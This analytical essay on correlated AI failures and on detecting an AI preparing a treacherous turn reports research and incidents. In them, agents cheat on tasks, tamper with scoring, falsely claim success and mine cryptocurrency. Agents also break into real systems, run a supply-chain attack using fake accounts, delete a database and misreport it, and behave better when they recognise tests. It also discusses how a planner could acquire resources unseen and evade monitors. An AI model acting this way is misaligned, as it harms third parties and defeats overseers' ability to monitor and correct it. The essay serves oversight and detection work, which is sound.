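If models share errors to different degrees, a company could try to choose ones that share few. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way of doing this without an answer key. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compress together. If *C* is the length of a text after compression, the distance between answers *x* and *y* is

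distance = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}

Two answers built in the same way compress well as one file, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance they could predict from the same answers with their characters shuffled, which left differences in how the models put text together.

In all ten benchmark families, pairs of models that were further apart on this measure chose the same wrong answer less often. The average partial correlation was −0.216 after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. This modest effect fell to about −0.11 with a stronger measure of meaning. When models voted in groups of five, groups chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The measure would be an easy way to decide which systems to test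 first, but a good score wouldn't prove that they fail independently.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a reason for low expectations. They measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, using 15 openly available models from five families. If the models accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, then

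P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

When the models' verdicts were read from their internal activity, pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the rate of shared error fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly. This can happen because shared error depends on each model's error rate as well as on ρ. By the formula, two models that each err 10% of the time, with ρ at 0.36, share an error 4.2% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, as does keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing each model's error rate to 8%. A company that switches to a less similar but less accurate model could easily end up worse off.

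Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works when nobody knows the right answer. Testers ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. Testers could ask several vendors' payment agents whether a supplier is sanctioned and, separately, whether it is not. The check misses models that are consistently wrong, as the agents would be if they relied on the same false entry in a sanctions list.

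### Vendors differ more in conduct

Vendors' models differ much more in how they behave when they could succeed by cheating than in the mistakes they make. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, including the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was at the low end, cheating in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the high end, cheated in 62.8%. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries. For example, one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

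This is evidence against the idea that all vendors' systems would fail together. The systems in a group can't all cheat in the same run more often than the one that cheats least, so any group that includes Astra would all cheat in at most 0.8% of such runs. The difference may come from fine-tuning, as Hubinger's critic would expect. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also thinks that cheating depends heavily on the particular training techniques.

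However, a model's cheating rate cannot be reliably predicted from its vendor. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so one company's models cover most of the range of cheating rates.

An average can also hide a weakness that the models share. A rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that a model cheats in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. If every other model also cheats in that scenario, the averages won't show the overlap, so measuring β requires results for each scenario.

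It is also doubtful whether systems that behave well in ordinary conditions would keep doing so in a shock. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four vendors and found that those that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. In the UK institute's own test, which used difficult cybersecurity tasks, all five models cheated, at rates between 7.8% and 14.1% (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The five models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose newer models took the seven best places in Gray Swan's ranking. The newer models may simply be better, but the harder tasks could also explain some of the difference in results.

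*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested the effect of difficult conditions more directly by running 16 models in pairs of environments that were identical except that one contained hazards, such as a fault in an app or a malicious instruction. Agents caused collateral damage in 1.5% of runs without hazards and 20.0% of runs with several at once. They wrongly claimed success in 27.4% of runs without hazards and 61.4% of runs with several. The six models that made the fewest false claims without hazards had the six largest increases when hazards were present. Rankings made under normal conditions could therefore be a poor guide to which systems would stay reliable in an emergency.

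### From shared wrong answers to shared dangerous actions

Models that agree on wrong answers may also take the same dangerous actions, because agents act on what they take to be true. If three vendors' models all misread a sanctions list, all three may block the same payments. But an agent's actions also depend on its instructions, tools and permissions, and on whether its training makes it stop and ask, so two agents with the same false belief could behave quite differently.

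The closest evidence comes from simulated trading. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 64 market situations and recorded what they bought or sold. It set aside the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the rest. The remaining choices were more alike among more capable models, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The provider result is weak because seven models make only 21 pairs. Still, it matches the pattern Kim and colleagues found in wrong answers, and it concerns actions rather than answers.

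Ross and colleagues then created something very similar to a shared trigger. They simulated markets in which copies of one model traded alongside random traders. In every round, each agent received eight comments claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. With neutral comments, every order had pushed the price towards its true value. With the false comments and AI agents doing all the trading, only 42% of orders from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so, 54% from its Claude Haiku 4.5, and 68% from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

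So one piece of false information can make models from two vendors act wrongly in the same direction. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, and a bad trade is much less serious than cutting off a city's power or ignoring an order to stop. We don't yet know whether models that share mistakes would also share actions like those.

An experiment could test this by taking both measurements on the same models. Researchers would record how often each pair gives the same wrong answers on ordinary benchmarks, then run the models as agents in matched environments, with and without a shock, and record every harmful action. If pairs that share more wrong answers also do harm in the same scenarios more often than their separate rates of harm would predict, benchmark results could replace some of the agent tests, which cost more to run. If not, the 60% agreement in Kim and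 colleagues' data has little bearing on the prior odds of a simultaneous failure.

Twenty models would give 190 pairs, but each model appears in 19 of them, so the pairs are not 190 independent pieces of evidence. Tieman and Markou handled the same problem by resampling whole models when they calculated their margins of error. The researchers should also record both when several agents do the same harmful thing, as we would typically expect from a shared trigger, and when they all do something harmful, perhaps in different ways. A simultaneous failure requires only the second, so a count of identical mistakes would miss an event in which one vendor's agents froze while another's started seizing resources.

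### How to run the test

Testers can measure the systems they depend on without waiting for that experiment. They should start with a service, such as getting fuel to power stations, and list every AI system whose failure would interrupt it. They should then test each system as its owner uses it, with the same instructions, tools, permissions and data, because two companies can buy the same model and set it up very differently. Adding a second instance of one of the models would show what near-total dependence between two systems looks like, and adding a simple rule-based program would provide a contrast.

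If testers expose every system to every shock, they can calculate the joint failure rate of any group afterwards, without choosing combinations in advance. They should keep the systems apart at this stage, because contact would mix failures that spread between systems with failures that share a cause. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that agents readily copy a cheat they have seen.

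The shocks should cover the dependencies in the table and at least one case in which nothing is technically wrong:

- a false entry in a list or data feed that several systems read
- a software update or date change that alters a familiar format
- the loss of a cloud host, including the vendor's control console
- a consistent false story in the news
- a genuine order to stop that arrives during a fraud alert
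- overstretched staff and weak supervision, with every input correct

The last of these helps distinguish a shared fault from a joint defection. Correct inputs don't trigger a brittle system's faults, so if several systems behave worse only because nobody is watching, testers should suspect the systems' goals. Good behaviour is less informative, since a misaligned system might recognise the test.

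Testers should run each test with and without the shock, keeping everything else the same, so they can tell what the shock changed. They should also combine shocks. In the study of hazards, 19% of the failures under combined hazards did not occur in any matching run with a single hazard. Where possible, people or fixed rules should score the results, because a model acting as judge may share the fault it is looking for. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that this shared failure can look just like genuine agreement.

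If *n* independent trials produce no joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ruling out the joint failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ in the five-system example would therefore take about 6,000 different shocks, which is hardly practical. Estimating β is much easier, because it only requires cases in which a given system has already failed. If 59 different shocks break that system and none of them also breaks all the other systems, a β of 5% or more is unlikely, at 95% confidence. Harsh shocks produce those 59 failures sooner, but the estimate then applies only to harsh conditions. Running each shock about five times helps to separate a stable weakness from bad luck, but the repeated runs still count as one shock.

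The results will go out of date quickly. Gray Swan's tracker lists five new models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, and a yearly test would miss most such changes. Testers could reasonably run a small set of shocks whenever a vendor replaces a model or a shared library or host changes, and the full set every three months. They should keep the scenarios private so that they don't end up in the next models' training data, and change some of them each time in case some do anyway.

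They should store the grid, along with the exact version of every system tested, where people can reach it without using those systems. If false entries in a sanctions list had made all three vendors' agents fail in 12 of 40 trials, investigators who found such an entry at 9:50 in the invented hour could write 30% in the shared-trigger column instead of guessing. A company could also use the grid to see which vendors' agents had survived the shocks that broke its own, which it would need to know before relying on switching vendors in an emergency.

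## Before onset: looking for one system's preparation

An AI that planned to act against human interests, and to survive the response, would usually need to acquire computers that nobody would switch off, money, access to other organisations' systems, and people's trust until it was ready. Acquiring these takes time and leaves traces in records that companies already keep, whereas brittle systems can fail without any such preparation.

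### What a planner would need, and who would have a record of it

In the table below, a credential is a password, key or token that gives access to a system, and a foothold is access that lets an intruder return to a machine later.

| What preparation would leave behind | Who would have a record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and money gathered in few hands | Cloud providers' bills, data centres' usage logs, banks' payment records | A growing business, a job that nobody remembered to stop, or an employee mining cryptocurrency |
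| Credentials kept after a task ends | The system that issues credentials and logs their use | Careless housekeeping, which is common among human staff too |
| Copies or footholds outside the vendor | The vendor's network logs, hosting companies' customer records | A customer's licensed copy, a backup, or theft by people |
| Different conduct when the AI thinks it is being tested | Test transcripts, the model's written reasoning, logs of ordinary use | A test reminds the model of the rules, or the model sees correctly that a simulated victim can't be hurt |

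Computing power and money are hard to track because no single company sees the total. A cloud provider can see that one customer has tripled its spending, but not that the same AI controls that customer and forty customers of other providers. Copies of a model outside the vendor's systems are a useful sign only if the vendor hasn't released the weights, because otherwise anyone could have downloaded them.

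An AI planning a treacherous turn might also have little need to seize control of anything. If a bank gives one instance authority over payments and a haulage firm gives another control of its lorries, the AI gets through ordinary sales what it would otherwise have to steal. There will be less preparation to find as companies hand over more authority.

When investigators find something, they can check whether the agent kept or used it after the task ended, and whether instances with unrelated tasks put money, files or access in the same place. A forgotten password that nobody uses again is probably untidiness. A shared destination, like the small hosting company in the earlier example, is harder to explain innocently, although copies of one model might all pick the same well-known host by default.

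### Agents that took more than anyone gave them

There are documented cases of agents taking computing power or spending money without permission. Most look like attempts to finish a job.

*The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) describes a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. When one experiment hit the researchers' time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it wrote a program that kept launching itself. The system was taking extra computing time, but only for its current experiment.

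The clearest case involving money is small. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31 without asking him. This was careless, but the agent was spending his money on a task he had given it, which is hardly a sign that it was gathering money for itself.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent that a team at Alibaba was training to do programming work. When a firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, the team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. It then matched the times of the alerts to its training logs and found that the agent was responsible. ROME had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, though it had not been instructed to do either. Mining doesn't help with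 a programming task, so this case looks more like resource acquisition than the others do. But the team treated it as a side effect of training the agent to use tools, and did not connect it to any later aim.

AI agents have also gained unauthorised access to systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found single instances acting without coordination, and no attempt to conceal the evidence. This fits a model pursuing its assigned target much better than it fits a model preparing for a treacherous turn, which would have had good reason to hide what it had done.

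Vendors other than Anthropic have had such incidents too. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites incidents involving models from Meta and OpenAI, whose agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In each case, the model's only assigned task was to complete a cybersecurity test. When several vendors' models overreach in the same kind of test, a shared tendency to finish the task by any means is a simpler explanation than several separate plans.

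### The UK incident of July 2026

The most closely studied incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. They investigated and found that agents in a routine cybersecurity test had been acting against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

In the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it attempted a supply-chain attack, an attempt to corrupt software that other people rely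 on. It submitted malicious code to a real project, created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Someone looking for a system that plans ahead would look for footholds such as fake identities and malicious code in a stranger's software. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed an incident involving both to find out why the model had acted as it did. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary because it can take in only a limited amount of text. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part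 in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator responding to its commands. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every run after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. That result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's.

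Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was probably trying to complete its task, although saying one thing and doing another can look like planning. It often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though human programmers also use such assistants. Every reason the researchers judged clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to go ahead. They call this motivated reasoning, but admit that the motive is hard to establish.

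The details seem to support them. The fake accounts were a way to get the code accepted, and the code was a way to reach the flag. An AI preparing for a later treacherous turn would have had little to gain and a lot to lose from harassing a stranger during a government test. Still, much of the evidence about motive comes from the model's own written reasoning. The UK researchers note that Anthropic's monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

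### Good behaviour in tests that models recognise

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. Among newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. The rate rose in newer OpenAI models, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

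The newer Anthropic models also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs, although it identified such a test 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. The improvement could therefore come from better training or better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the cause. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

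A model planning a treacherous turn would attack less when it suspected a test, but so would a model with no such plan if the test reminded it of the rules. Researchers could learn more by making the same challenges harder to recognise as tests. If the attacks returned as the model became less suspicious, its good behaviour would depend on believing that someone was watching. That still wouldn't prove it had a plan, because a model could, like a driver near a police car, behave better when watched without planning anything.

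GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the instructions, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to someone it believed was real.

The reasons models gave for not attacking matter as much as the attack rates. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5, which never delivered an attack either, mostly reasoned about practical obstacles. Its score of zero is much less reassuring, because those obstacles may disappear as models improve.

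Sabotaging AI safety research would serve a long-term plan more directly than capturing a flag. In another set of tests, UK AISI found that Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage attempts 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. The institute urges caution about these results too, partly because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

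### Why METR judged the risk to be low

A vendor can argue that a hidden planner won't cause a catastrophe because the model has no harmful hidden goals, because it couldn't carry out a plan unnoticed, or because the company would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes all three arguments. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, undetected misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm.

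METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

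Relying on capability makes sense here because the evidence for it is harder to fake than good conduct. A model that keeps failing at long, difficult tasks probably can't carry out a long, difficult plan, unless it is failing on purpose. The review was light, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

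An argument that relies on a model's limited capability stops holding as models improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on one for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Doing research is a different skill from hiding a plan, but faster research would make any capability test go out of date sooner.

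METR's judgement is about catastrophes, so it allows for a misaligned model that is too weak to cause one. If something like the invented hour happened while recent tests showed that no model could coordinate an attack on banks, hauliers and power companies, investigators should either think it less likely that a single AI planned it or conclude that the tests were wrong.

### How much silence is worth

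If investigators search all these records and find nothing, the main objection to taking comfort from this is that a capable planner would have left no evidence in them. This objection is easier to judge with numbers, so the discussion below uses probabilities, all of them illustrative.

The investigators start with a 20% probability of a planner and an 80% probability of a shared trigger. If there is a planner, they expect to find nothing 60% of the time. Some planners would hide well, some would already have all the access they needed, and some would act as soon as they were able to, like Bostrom's AI with the electrodes. If there is only a shared trigger, they expect to find nothing 95% of the time, which leaves 5% for innocent traces that look like preparation. Then

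P(planner, given silence) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.12 / 0.88 ≈ 14%

The odds formula gives the same answer. Finding no traces reduced the probability only from 20% to 14%, while finding them would have raised it to 0.08 / 0.12, or about 67%. The search was worth doing even though its most likely result was a small change.

Now suppose the objection is completely right, and no planner ever leaves a trace. Silence is then certain if there is a planner, and the probability of a planner becomes 0.20 / 0.96, or about 21%, up from 20% before the search. So even if planners hide perfectly, a clean search gives investigators almost no reason to become more suspicious, and anyone who is very worried afterward must have already been very worried.

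Repeating the search doesn't help if it misses the same planners every time. If 60% of planners leave nothing in a set of records, even a hundred searches of those records cannot bring the probability below 14%. Investigators would need to search a different kind of record.

They would also need to know how good their search is. Anthropic's initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of its four break-ins. The scan missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access, and the company found the fourth incident there months after it happened, while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

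Finding all four known cases again is a useful check. But if we treat them as independent trials, the result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a search that catches only 47% of such cases. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, so it could also easily have missed an agent that kept a credential inside a company's own network.

The absence of incidents in ordinary use is even weaker evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it was more confident in its conclusion because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence that the model isn't reckless, but a model that was planning patiently would also have behaved well in those weeks.

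The best reply to the objection is that planners probably won't become good at everything at once. To stay hidden, a misaligned AI must know what people will record and must correctly judge when it can succeed. If it acquires its goals before that judgement, it will try too early and somebody will probably notice. There is some evidence of such unevenness. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without their company's knowledge or permission, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), which summarises METR's findings, agents at the time could plausibly have started minimal rogue deployments but not made them very robust.

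If investigators would expect a planner to leave no sign of early failures only 30% of the time, finding none reduces the probability of a planner from 20% to about 7%. How much this helps depends on the order in which the abilities arrive, as in the dispute over warning shots. Vendors could also weaken the evidence by accident. If they correct every clumsy attempt they catch and change nothing else, the misaligned models that remain will be the ones they can't catch.

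A more immediate problem is that agents already leave suspicious traces apparently without any long-term plan. They have created fake accounts, broken into companies and mined cryptocurrency. Suppose that, because of this overreach, investigators would find such traces 30% of the time even when a shared trigger caused the failure, instead of 5%. Finding traces would then raise the probability that one system planned it only from 20% to 25%, and finding nothing would lower it only to about 18%. Vendors that stop their agents from overreaching on ordinary tasks would therefore also make real preparation easier to recognise.

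## Arranging who collects the evidence

Most of the suspicious traces described so far were found in the records of one organisation, usually the one running the AI. Evidence of a simultaneous failure would be more scattered. If agents at three banks refuse the same payments, each bank and each vendor sees a small fault, and the cluster is visible only to someone who compares their reports. A thorough search of one vendor's records could therefore find an AI planning a treacherous turn but miss a simultaneous failure. Pooling short incident reports could easily reveal the simultaneous failure without exposing the planning.

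### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its own models' transcripts, network logs and credentials | A simultaneous failure, because it sees only its own models' part in it |
| Cloud provider | Its customers' bills, accounts and volume of traffic | A planner that rents from several providers, and the reason for most failures, since it doesn't normally read its customers' data |
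| Company using AI | What its agents did, what data they read and what harm followed | A planner's preparation elsewhere, and the same fault at other companies |
| Government | What others report, and what it can legally demand | Preparation that no law counts as an incident, and clusters of faults too small to report |

Some parties can see more than the table suggests. A bank that buys from three vendors can spot a small cluster of failures by itself, and a cloud provider that hosts all three vendors' systems would notice if they stopped in the same minute. A vendor may see less, because some customers run its models on their own servers.

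A simple calculation shows how much pooling can help. Suppose each of five vendors normally receives an average of one complaint a day about agents refusing legitimate payments. If complaints arrive independently, the probability of receiving *k* of them when the average is λ is

P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

One day, each of the five vendors receives three. A single vendor would get three or more about once every 12 ordinary days, so it would have no reason to worry. But the five together would get 15 or more only about once in 12 years.

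In practice, complaints won't be fully independent, so whoever pools the reports would have to learn from past data how complaints cluster on an ordinary bad day. The alarm also wouldn't identify the cause.

### A warning system built mainly for one scenario

Governments already have a method for combining scattered warning signs. During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies developed *Indications and Warning* to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. Analysts first list *indicators*, the developments to watch for, and then collect *indications*, the evidence that those developments are happening.

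Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. They propose seven indicators:

- *scheming*: secretly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing aligned
- *manipulation*: exploiting vulnerable users, or working with other AI systems to get round human control
- *deception*: systematically giving people false beliefs
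- *self-preserving behaviour*: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- *unauthorised resource acquisition*: obtaining access, tools or outside help without permission
- *goal misgeneralisation*: competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in new situations
- *model and behaviour drift*: gradually losing good behaviour over repeated use and updates

Most of the seven warning signs describe a system acting against the people in charge of it, so they are much more useful for detecting a planned treacherous turn than an accident. The payment agents that received the corrupted sanctions list would show none of them, because the agents worked as designed and the data was wrong. A simultaneous failure of brittle systems could therefore begin while the warning level was still zero.

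The warning levels have a different problem, which is easiest to see if we split IST's descriptions into two columns. *Spread* is how widely a behaviour occurs, and *depth* is how far it goes in a single case.

| IST level | What it requires about spread | What it requires about depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere | Nothing |
| 1 | Indications only in research or tests | Nothing |
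| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on one indicator | Nothing |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern | Two or more indicators in one system, or growing sophistication |
| 4 | Widespread incidents | Three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Harm at scale, with effects cascading between systems | Broken controls and corrections that don't work |

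IST's ladder gives no clear way to classify one of its own examples. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that the deletion could not be reversed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count this as deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming. Those three indicators, together with the concealment and the harm, fit Level 4. But the researchers also describe the case as isolated and quickly contained, which fits Level 2.

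In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma distinguishes Level 3, where people can still reverse what is happening, from Level 4, where they may be losing that ability. It is sensible to ask about reversibility, but doing so adds a third variable to the same ladder.

It would be better to score spread and depth separately, for example like this:

| Score | Spread | Depth |
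|---|---|---|
| 0 | Research settings only | An open mistake, within the system's permissions |
| 1 | One vendor's model in a single real incident | The system exceeds its permissions to finish a task |
| 2 | One vendor's models at several organisations | It also hides what it did, or keeps its access afterwards |
| 3 | Several vendors' models | It repeatedly pursues something that no assigned task required |

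On this scale, the deleted database scores 1 for spread and 2 for depth, and the corrupted sanctions list scores 3 and 0. Adding the scores would give 3 in both cases and hide the fact that investigators need to search one vendor's records in the database case but look for a shared trigger in the sanctions list case. High scores for both spread and depth would suggest a joint defection, or a planner that had hijacked other vendors' systems.

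*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is a precedent for using two scores. It plots 12 loss-of-control scenarios by severity and persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. Both describe an event's consequences, so they don't replace spread and depth, but persistence is close to Verma's question about reversibility and would make a reasonable third score.

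Depth will be the harder of the two to score, because it often depends on judging why a system did something. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether an agent hid a mistake or just described it badly. They should record the behaviour along with the score, so that others can check the score.

### What developers have to report

By late 2026 some AI developers had legal duties to report incidents. California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event as critical:

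- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

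The last kind could cover an AI's preparation for a treacherous turn, if the developer noticed it. The other three kinds all require serious harm, so nothing in the list covers a series of minor faults in several vendors' models. SB 53 is therefore better at catching early signs of a treacherous turn than of a simultaneous failure.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Developers can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets deadlines for a first report. These deadlines are counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

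| Type of incident under the EU Code | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code suits a simultaneous failure somewhat better because it explicitly covers infrastructure and sets the shortest reporting deadline for it, but a blackout that ended by lunchtime might not count as irreversible. In the hypothetical hour, neither set of rules would clearly have required a report about the refused payments or the diverted lorries. Both also require developers to do the reporting, although the banks and haulage firms would see the damage first. California partly fills this gap by letting members of the public file reports.

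California has already had a real case that fell below its threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said SB 53 did not require the incident to be reported (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked for a stronger one. It wanted developers to monitor models for possible serious incidents during training and evaluation too (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*).

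*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, says that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but does not take effect until January 2027. California has also passed two AI auditing laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that one sets criteria for independent verification organisations and the other requires a register of auditors by 2029. Auditors could check whether a vendor keeps the records it would need, but they are no substitute for prompt reports.

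### The Medicare breach

A reporting deadline can do little by itself, as the slow discovery of a real break-in shows. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

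The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept its access. The model was for internal use only and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. On the scale above, this incident scores 1 for both spread and depth.

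OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message about 35 hours after it arrived. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email.

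OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry in October that it had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

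Waiting for a complete account is a bad rule when other organisations may hold the rest of the evidence, though it is understandable in an ordinary investigation. OpenAI could not have known from its own logs whether another vendor's agents had entered the same portal, but a two-line message on 12 August would have let Services Australia check.

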